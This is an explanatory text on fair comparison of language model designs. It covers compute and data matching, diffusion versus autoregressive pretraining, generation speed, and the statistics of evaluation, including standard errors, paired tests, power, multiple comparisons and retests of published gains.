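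*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this estimate for a dense autoregressive Transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token. The estimate can be misleading in other cases.

The formula 6ND leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a standard Transformer that represents each token by d numbers and reads L tokens at a time, these comparisons increase the formula's total by a fraction of about L/(12d). With d = 4,096, the increase is 8% for texts of 4,096 tokens and 267% for texts of 131,072 tokens. It is about twice as large for a diffusion model, which also compares each token with later ones. A linear model's computation per token doesn't grow with text length, so a linear model and a Transformer matched on 6ND can perform very different numbers of operations.

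Mixture-of-experts models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If a model has 8 billion parameters but uses 1 billion for each token, the estimate of its operations should use N = 1 billion. Using the total would overstate the operations eightfold.

The token count D includes a token each time the model reads it, so one pass over 96 billion tokens and 96 passes over 1 billion tokens give the same compute C, although the second model sees far less distinct text. Models trained with equal compute can also differ in how many predictions they learn from. A masked diffusion model learns only from the masked tokens, on average about half of all tokens, so an autoregressive model gets about twice as many predictions to learn from in each pass.

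### Matching parameters, then operations

Suppose a team compares a dense design with a mixture-of-experts design, and trains every model on 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 60 |
| Mixture of experts | 8 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 56 |
| Small dense model | 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 50 |

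The dense model outperforms the mixture of experts by 4 points if both have the same total number of parameters, but the mixture of experts outperforms the dense model by 6 if both use the same number of operations. The first result matters to someone short of memory, and the second to someone short of computing time.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained real models of these three kinds, with 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Their diffusion models generally ranked as in the table. But among their autoregressive models, the mixture of experts came last and the small dense model beat the large one, because with so little text the extra parameters made these models worse. So whether the two designs swap places can depend on a third resource, the amount of unique text.

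### Diffusion models and repeated text

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of human writing, so developers may increasingly have to train models on the same text many times. Earlier studies found that masked diffusion models need up to 16 times as many training operations as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. But those studies used each token only once, so more operations always came with more text, and it was unclear whether the diffusion models needed more operations or more text.

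*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* separates them. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, with up to 800 passes. They used the same training settings for both. These are the results for 100 million tokens, where the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
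| Loss after one pass, at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Lowest loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Passes needed for the lowest loss | 50 | 500 |
| Training operations of the best model | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.24 × 10²⁰ |

The autoregressive models were far ahead at first. But with more passes over the training text, they overfit, memorising it and getting worse at predicting new text. The diffusion models kept improving and ended with a perplexity of at most 35, compared with 41 for the autoregressive models. The best diffusion model used 29 times as many operations, but using that many on the autoregressive models would not have helped with these settings.

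Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that masking protects against overfitting because it gives the model a different prediction task each time a text is repeated. In support of this, they trained autoregressive models on texts with the tokens in up to 16 different orders. The more orders they used, the closer these models came to diffusion models.

They also estimated how many operations diffusion needs to catch up. The number is proportional to U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens, so doubling the unique tokens multiplies the operations needed by about 4.5. Their formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens and 7 × 10²¹ for 1 billion.

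Ni and colleagues found crossovers at larger scales. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total and varied how many were unique. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive model on benchmarks during the run, and it did about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion unique tokens. With much more unique text, it had not overtaken the autoregressive model by the end of the run. The crossover came earlier for larger models and slightly later with cleaner text.

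Ni and colleagues also trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 passes. The diffusion model took the lead early on one pair of coding benchmarks, but only near the end on another. The training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while the formula from Prabhudesai and colleagues puts the crossover for 10 billion tokens at about 10²⁴. The formula concerns the best loss at any model size, whereas Ni and colleagues compared benchmark scores at one size. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on a formula fitted to at most 100 million tokens.

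### Did the autoregressive models have the wrong settings?

The main objection to these results is that both teams used the common weight decay value of 0.1 for both designs. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step, which makes memorising harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value when autoregressive models train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power.

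The same training setting can also affect autoregressive and diffusion models differently. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where models were trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, removing weight decay made the autoregressive models much worse but hardly affected the diffusion models.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. With the usual settings, the diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six benchmarks and the autoregressive model 46.8%. Increasing the autoregressive model's weight decay to 0.5 raised its average to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised it to 51.3%. Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout, which improved their autoregressive models but didn't close the gap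 with the diffusion models. Differences in data and model size may explain the different results.

The most direct test comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained both designs on 100 million unique tokens with normal and with strong weight decay. The table shows the loss for three model sizes:

| Model | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
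| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues reproduced diffusion's lead at every size. With strong weight decay, both designs improved and the autoregressive models were slightly ahead. That lead is too small to show which design is better, because the diffusion losses are upper bounds and the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grow. Xu and colleagues call the results comparable and conclude that weak settings for the autoregressive models largely explain the earlier difference.

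The autoregressive models also took much less compute to train. At 257 million parameters, the best one needed 16 passes over the training data, while the diffusion models were trained for 500.

Training-time augmentation can also give autoregressive models some of diffusion's advantage. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoregressive model on 75 million tokens. Its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes over the data and then rose. They then replaced some input tokens with random ones, reversed some texts, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. Together, these changes lowered the minimum to 3.805.

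Several teams have found that diffusion models outperform autoregressive models with standard settings. At small scales, most of this lead disappears when the autoregressive models get settings suited to repeated text. Xu and colleagues tested diffusion only up to 664 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, so we can't tell from their results whether the much larger coding model would also lose its lead.

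### Which design writes faster?

An autoregressive model can cache its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each new token takes little extra work. A plain diffusion model can't do this because every position depends on every other one, so it has to reprocess the whole text at each step. According to Ni and colleagues, a single diffusion step takes roughly as many operations as generating the entire text autoregressively.

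Diffusion can still be faster, because operations are only part of what takes time. To generate one token autoregressively for one user, a graphics processor loads all of the model's weights from memory and uses each once, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. A diffusion step uses each loaded weight for every position in the text, so the processor does much more computation per load.

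How diffusion compares with autoregressive generation on speed depends on the number of sampling steps. *Transfer Learning for Text Diffusion Models* (Han, Kenealy and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 milliseconds per autoregressive token and 179 per diffusion step. At these speeds, generating 4,000 tokens takes 56 seconds autoregressively and 1.8 seconds with 10 diffusion steps, which is consistent with the 30-fold speedup the paper reports for that length. Diffusion would take as long as autoregressive generation with 313 steps, and 12 minutes with one step per token.

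Fewer steps can also mean worse text. Han and colleagues tested a small diffusion model on programming problems, giving it 80 attempts at each. It solved 5.5% of the problems with 5 steps, 12.2% with 10 and 16.7% with 20. The number of steps made almost no difference when the model gave short answers to questions about a passage. A speed claim therefore needs a quality score from the same run.

**Caching.** Developers can give diffusion models a partial cache by having them write in blocks from left to right. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* that this made a diffusion model two to three times as fast. The comparison also depends on whether the autoregressive baseline has a cache. In *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025), diffusion models finished sooner than an autoregressive model without a cache at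 about 64 steps or fewer, but had to use about 32 steps or fewer to beat the same model with a cache. They never needed fewer operations per token.

**Batch size.** A server usually handles several requests in a batch. An autoregressive model then uses each loaded weight for all of them, which removes much of diffusion's advantage. Kim and colleagues found that with short prompts, the autoregressive model's throughput kept growing up to 16 simultaneous requests, while the diffusion model's levelled off at about 8, at a much lower speed. With long prompts, the diffusion model also ran out of memory sooner.

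**Hardware.** On the graphics card used in most of Kim and colleagues' tests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once a program does more than about 200 operations per byte it loads. Autoregressive generation stays well below this threshold, while plain diffusion exceeds it on longer texts. A chip with more arithmetic power but the same memory speed would therefore help diffusion more.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, compared the speed of three open models using the same software library, number format and graphics processor, and had each model generate the same number of tokens. LLaMA 3.1, an autoregressive model, was generally the fastest, followed by a model that uses diffusion within blocks, and then by LLaDA, a plain diffusion model. The diffusion models were sometimes faster than LLaMA for a single request when they used a cache and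 generated several tokens per step, but they fell behind as the batch grew.

These results are for open models from 2025. In both Kim's and Peng's basic tests, the diffusion models finished only about one token per step, which wastes their main advantage. Google and Inception have claimed speedups of up to ten times for their diffusion models. Peng and colleagues point out that when a fast model is closed, outsiders can't tell whether its speed comes from the design or from better engineering.

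### One recipe for all, or a search for each?

The simplest rule for tuning is to train every model with the same settings. This takes little compute, and nobody can accuse the researchers of tuning their own design more carefully. But the settings usually come from work on an older design.

Prabhudesai and colleagues took their training settings from a study of autoregressive models and thought this might slightly favour those models. Ni and colleagues considered such settings unfair to diffusion and suspected that its lead had been underestimated. Later results suggest that the settings instead favoured diffusion. Settings chosen for one architecture can still be wrong for it under the conditions of a particular test. The earlier study varied the number of passes over the data but left weight decay at 0.1, so it never tuned that value for heavy repetition.

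The alternative is to search for good settings separately for each design, with equal effort, which requires a way to measure effort. For their autoregressive model with 257 million parameters, Xu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes. For diffusion, they copied the autoregressive weight decay and kept the other settings from Prabhudesai and colleagues. The number of trials was very unequal, but the 27 autoregressive runs took 504 passes in total, about as many as a single diffusion run. Running 27 diffusion trials of 500 passes each would have taken 13,500 passes.

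Researchers can rarely afford a proper hyperparameter search for large models. Allen-Zhu estimates that one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model costs roughly $100,000. Allen-Zhu still searched a wide range of learning rates and trained every configuration at its two or three best ones, and covered the cost by not repeating runs with different random seeds.

Equal tuning effort can still favour the familiar design, because researchers know roughly where its good settings lie and waste fewer trials. Newer designs may also have more settings to tune, such as the masking schedule of a diffusion model. With three values per setting, 27 trials cover every combination of three settings but only a ninth of the combinations of five.

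Researchers with enough compute should search for each design's hyperparameters separately, since this gives each design a chance to do well. The paper should report the ranges it tried and whether the best value lay at the edge of a range, which would suggest that the search stopped too early. If a full search takes too much compute, researchers can train each design twice, once with its own usual recipe and once with the other's. If each design wins with its own recipe, the comparison reveals more about the recipes than about the designs.

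### Equal for what purpose?

Which resource to match depends on which one the reader is short of. A team modelling a language with few written texts can rent more processors but can't get more text, so it should compare designs on the same text, with as many passes and as much tuning as each can use. On current evidence, that comparison is close to a tie at small scales. A company with plenty of text and a fixed training budget should match operations, which favours autoregressive models. A busy chat service should compare tokens per second at equal quality, on the same hardware with large batches, though the result might differ for an app that serves one person at a time.

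The claim "diffusion beats autoregressive" is incomplete unless it states which resource the researchers held equal. A more useful version would be that on 100 million unique tokens, with a weight decay of 0.1 and as many passes as helped each design, diffusion reached a loss of 3.55, against 3.71 for autoregressive, but used 29 times as many training operations. That result may appeal to a reader who has little text and many processors, but it doesn't apply to one who has plenty of text and few processors.

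## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Even under equal conditions, one of two systems will usually score a little higher by luck. Suppose the team behind Cedar, our hypothetical summariser, runs it and BART on 500 articles, and an editor marks each summary as accurate or inaccurate. Cedar gets 82% and BART gets 80%. Chance could have produced this two-point lead in three ways:

- The 500 articles may happen to suit Cedar.
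- If the systems sample their output, each would write different summaries on a second try.
- Training starts from random values and takes the data in random order, so a second training run would produce a slightly different Cedar. This is seed noise.

Which of these matter depends on the claim:

| Claim | Choice of articles | Sampling of outputs | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar does better on these 500 articles | Ignore | Count | Ignore |
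| This copy of Cedar does better on news in general | Count | Count | Ignore |
| Cedar's design is better than BART's | Count | Count | Count |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a claim about only the questions in a benchmark is rarely the interesting one. Such a claim suits a driving test with published questions, or a list of famous open problems, but most benchmarks are supposed to represent a wider ability. Wang therefore criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because its error bars cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

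A larger test set reduces the first two kinds of chance but not the third, because a lucky training run can affect all of a model's outputs at once. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. A test based only on the items found significant differences more often than it should have on the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions, and less often than it should have on another benchmark, HellaSwag. A claim about a design therefore needs several training runs of each system.

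### The standard error

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if researchers drew a new set of items of the same size. For n independent items whose scores have a standard deviation of s, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{or, for right-or-wrong items,} \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of items that the system got right. BART's 80% on 500 articles has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many articles.

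Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises researchers to print the standard error under each score, along with the number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that the common formula for the standard error usually gives error bars that are far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, if a system gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

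A standard error also does not measure bias, such as a judge model's preference for bullet points. A larger test set reduces the standard error but not the bias, so it makes the biased result look more certain.

### Comparing systems item by item

If Cedar and BART had summarised different articles, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 2.5 points, and a lead would have to reach about 5 points to be significant. But they summarised the same articles, and some articles are hard for both. A paired test uses this by looking at each article separately:

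| | BART accurate | BART inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar accurate | 380 | 30 |
| Cedar inaccurate | 20 | 70 |

The 450 articles on which the systems agree don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the 50 on which they disagree. If b and c are the numbers of articles that only one system got right, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-20)^2}{50} = 2$$

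This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that if the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 16% of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so Cedar's lead is not significant. An exact calculation gives 0.20. The software library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and a corrected formula otherwise.

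The same two-point lead could be significant if the systems disagreed on fewer items. With 20 disagreements, split 15 to 5, the formula gives a p-value of 0.025 and the exact calculation gives 0.04. Readers can't work out these p-values from the two percentages, which is a good reason for researchers to publish their results for each item.

For ratings or ROUGE scores, the paired method subtracts one system's score from the other's on each article and computes the standard error of these differences. Cedar's lead has a paired standard error of 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. BLEU needs another method because it pools matches from the whole test set. A program swaps the two systems' outputs on a random selection of items, recomputes the difference in BLEU, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

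When only the overall scores are public, Wang suggests estimating the paired standard error of a difference from the standard error of one score, since the two are usually about equal. For Cedar and BART, this rule of thumb gives 1.8 points, a little more than the true 1.4. Wang derived it from tests with right and wrong answers, so it may not hold for ratings of prose.

Researchers can also have each system produce several outputs per item and average the scores. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging. Averaging lowers the threshold because scores often vary more between a model's own answers to the same item than they do with the choice of items.

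Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers with less computation, because this changes the system being tested and may not help. In one of Miller's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero makes every answer predictable but pushes the score on each question to 0 or 1. The total variance stays the same, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

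### Items that belong together

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. If the Cedar team had taken 100 articles and written five summaries of each, the 500 results would contain less information than results from 500 articles. When m items share each source and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With five summaries per article and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.73, from 1.8 points to 3.1. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error there was 0.44 when calculated as if the questions were independent, and 1.34 when calculated correctly.

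Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a score varies when test items share sources, using school maths problems that a program generates from templates by changing the names and numbers. The score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect is much smaller when items from one source have less in common. Drawing 40 SWE-bench Verified programming tasks from two software projects, instead of at random, raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

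*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that estimate how difficult each item is and how much each source of variation contributes.

### Statistical power

Cedar's lead was not significant, but this doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If Cedar is truly two points better, a test with 500 articles has only about 29% power.

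Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* why low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If 65% of all people prefer system B to system A, a survey of 100 people will detect this more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 people will detect it only about 30% of the time. In the smaller survey, at least 18 people (72%) have to choose B for a significant result in its favour, so every such result exaggerates B's lead. Occasionally a small survey will even find a significant preference for A. If researchers publish only their significant results, many of the published gains will be exaggerated.

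Miller gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. For a paired test with 80% power at the 5% level, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on an item. Part of V, ω², comes from differences between items. The rest comes from random variation in each system's outputs and shrinks if researchers average K outputs per item. For Cedar and BART, V is about 0.1, so detecting a two-point lead takes about 1,950 articles. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

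Wang's rule of thumb and Miller's formula together give a rough guide for systems that score about 80%, with one output per item:

| Items | Standard error of one score | Lead needed for significance | True lead that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Card and colleagues checked whether the tests in GLUE, a popular language-understanding collection, had enough power to detect the gains claimed by papers reporting a new best result. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points, but a paper would have needed a gain of 1.62 points for adequate power. Two other GLUE tests were also underpowered, while the larger ones were mostly adequate. They estimate that 46% of the claimed improvements came from tests with enough power. In translation,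 a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

Human evaluations were worse. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In their simulations, three raters and 100 items were usually too few to detect a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even the English teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues rated human stories only 0.65 points above GPT-2's for coherence. To detect a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, researchers would need ten or more ratings for each of 100 items, even if the raters were unusually consistent.

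### When 500 examples are enough

Maynez and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They drew random samples from each of their datasets and checked how often a statistical test could distinguish between models, across the 45 pairs of ten model settings. For most datasets, 500 examples were enough for a stable ranking, and for some, 100 were.

This is because most of their models were far apart. On XSum, ROUGE-L ranged from 10.0 for one prompted model to 38.3 for a fine-tuned one. Halving the gap between two systems quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Suppose the difference between two systems' ROUGE-L scores on an article has a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting fine-tuned PaLM's 7.9-point lead over prompted PaLM would then take only about 28 articles, while detecting its 0.5-point lead over LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs, would take about 7,000.

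Maynez and colleagues say that comparing models that perform similarly takes more examples. Their result is useful for someone who wants to rank very different systems using few examples, or to check whether a model is improving during training. A researcher who presents a new summariser usually has to detect a smaller difference. The average improvement in the papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed was 0.5 ROUGE points.

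When the budget is limited, Maynez and colleagues prefer small samples from several tasks to one large sample from a single task. In their example, a task ranks two models wrongly 10% of the time with 500 examples and 5% with 1,000. Two independent tasks with 500 examples each would both be wrong only 1% of the time, but their results would disagree 18% of the time, and the researcher would then have to run more tests to find out which is right.

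### Many tests, many runs

A test at the 5% level finds a difference between equally good systems one time in twenty. A paper that makes 19 such comparisons has a much higher chance of at least one false result:

$$1-0.95^{19} = 0.62$$

If the tests are two-sided, some of these results would favour the rival, so the chance of at least one false win for the new system is 38%. Both figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores for the same summaries rise and fall together, which makes a false result somewhat less likely.

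The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 19 would need a p-value below 0.0026. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models, using their published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. All three would have been significant without it, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not use a paired test, which might well have shown these gaps to be significant.

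A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the researchers made, but readers see only the ones in the paper. Suppose two designs are equally good, and a team trains its own design ten times but the baseline once. The best of the 11 runs is equally likely to be any of them, so the team's best run beats the baseline with probability 10/11, or 91%. If seed noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The team should therefore report the average and spread of all ten runs. Choosing among datasets after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing among runs.

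### Averages over many tasks

Many papers and leaderboards rank systems by their average over several tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the highest average, and proposes three checks. If δ is the winner's lead on a task and k is the number of tasks, the checks use

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of }\delta}{\text{standard deviation of }\delta}, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{\text{tasks won}}{k}, \qquad \text{breakdown point} = \frac{r}{k}$$

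where r is the smallest number of tasks whose removal would cost the winner its lead. Suppose Cedar is ahead of BART by 12 points on one dataset and by 1 point on three others, and behind by 1 point on the remaining six. Its average lead is 0.9 points, and the checks give these results:

| Check | Fails at or below | Cedar's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size (d) | 0.2 | 0.22 | Passes |
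| Win rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails |
| Breakdown point | 0.2 | 0.1 | Fails |

Cedar has the higher average because of a single dataset, and BART does better on most of them.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, comparing every pair among the top 20 models on each (14 on two leaderboards). In about 52% of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. The failure rate was lower on the two language-model leaderboards (39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench) and reached 75% on one time-series leaderboard. On MMLU, it was 53% among the top ten models but 20% among the top 60, so the order is least reliable at the top, where papers are most likely to claim a record.

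These rates depend partly on the thresholds. If a model only has to win more than half of the tasks, the rates for MMLU and LiveBench fall to 35% and 36%. The effect size does not depend on the number of tasks. Multiplying it by the square root of that number gives the paired t-statistic, which has to be about 2 or more for significance. An effect size of 0.2 gives a t-statistic of 0.6 with 8 tasks and 1.5 with 57, so a model can pass this check with a lead that is not statistically significant.

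One objection is that "state of the art" need only mean the highest average, since someone who has to pick one model will reasonably pick that one. Oh accepts that averages help people choose, but not that they justify a claim of general superiority. The model with the best MMLU average could disappoint a buyer who needs one for teaching chemistry. A low win rate can also occur because a benchmark combines tasks that require very different skills, and the checks can't distinguish this from weak evidence.

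The objection is sound when the mix of tasks resembles the buyer's own work. If each of the ten datasets, including the one on which Cedar leads by 12 points, represents a tenth of a newspaper's articles, the newspaper should choose Cedar despite the two failed checks. Few readers have such a mix, so Oh suggests that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the win rate and effect size next to the average. They can calculate both from results they already have.

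## Do published gains survive against a well-tuned baseline?

A statistical test can show that a lead is too large to be luck, but not that the baseline was well tuned. If a team tunes its own design well and BART badly, fifty repeat runs of each will make the false lead look more certain. To find out whether a published gain is real, other researchers have to retrain both the new design and the baseline with equal care. When they have done this, most gains have shrunk or disappeared. But a retest can miss a real improvement if the models are too small, the training is too short or the tests don't measure what improved.

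### Old designs with new settings

In 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, and the LSTM was the standard design. Published perplexities put two newer designs ahead of it: the recurrent highway network, and NAS, which a program had found by searching through thousands of candidates. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic tuner to search for good settings for all three. These are perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

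| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved every design, but it improved the LSTM most, moving it from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved least because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is almost unavoidable when developing a new design.

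Good settings for one dataset can also be poor for another. On Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, an LSTM with the settings that suited Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3. After tuning on Wikitext-2, it reached 65.9. The highway network reached 75.6 there, so it would have wrongly appeared better than the LSTM if the LSTM had kept its Penn Treebank settings.

The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of these models, which is practical only because they are tiny. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, took an approach that needs less compute. They added more than 40 proposed changes, one at a time, to a Transformer with 223 million parameters and kept the training settings the same. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

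Most of the changes that did help made small adjustments to a formula, added parameters or computing time, or came from developers who had used the same software as Narang and colleagues. The last group suggests that a gain can depend on details of the software. Two of the small adjustments, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, are now standard in open models such as Llama, so the method did identify changes that lasted.

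Fixed settings may put new designs at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, and the best lowered the loss to 2.27, which closed more than half of the gap. But the configurations that worked applied the layer 2 times instead of 16, which removed much of what made the design new.

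Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special settings. This standard is sensible for a developer who wants to add the change to an existing model, but too strict for a researcher who wants to know how good a design can be.

### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with newer modifications and larger models. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and compared average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. They count 20 modifications, but one of these is the baseline, so they tested 19.

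About half of the changes concern attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from earlier tokens. Attention gives each token a weight, usually using softmax, a formula that makes the weights positive and add up to 1. Softpick, as Zhao and colleagues implemented it, subtracts the average weight from each one and replaces negative results with zero. If four tokens have weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the average is 0.25, so the first token's weight becomes 0.45 and the others become zero.

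The table shows how far some of the changes moved the average score, in percentage points. The second column comes from a repeat with 3 billion parameters:

| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | +0.4 | +1.1 |
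| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| HyperConnections | −2.0 | training failed |
| AttnRes | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | −6.2 | training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

At the smaller size, six changes scored above the baseline by more than twice the seed noise, six scored below it by more than that, and seven fell in between. Only the gains from Softpick and HybridNorm remained statistically significant after correction for 19 tests. HybridNorm moves some of the steps that rescale numbers inside the network. Zhao and colleagues also tried it at 3 billion parameters with three seeds, and each time training broke down within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps.

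### Does the count hold up?

The two significant gains are less certain than they look. Zhao and colleagues estimated the seed noise from three baseline runs and treated the estimate as exact. If we allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, HybridNorm's single result has a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant even without a correction.

Softpick has better support because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times. All three runs beat all three baseline runs, and the two repeats scored as high on average as the first. A test on these six runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which would be convincing for a single planned comparison but is above the 0.0026 threshold after correcting for 19 tests. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the corrected p-value of 0.00015 in the paper's main table suggests.

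The noise may also be larger than the estimate. The paper is inconsistent about whether the seeds changed the order of the training data. If the order stayed fixed, the three runs left out one source of variation.

The results at 3 billion parameters are more favorable to the changes than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, each by a wider margin than at 1.2 billion. Six of the seven had not passed the correction at the smaller size, including the pair that came first at the larger one. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so a single run that scored low by chance could have made all seven look good. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, that run would have to be more than four standard deviations too low. Several of these changes may well bring small gains that one run at 1.2 billion parameters couldn't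 confirm.

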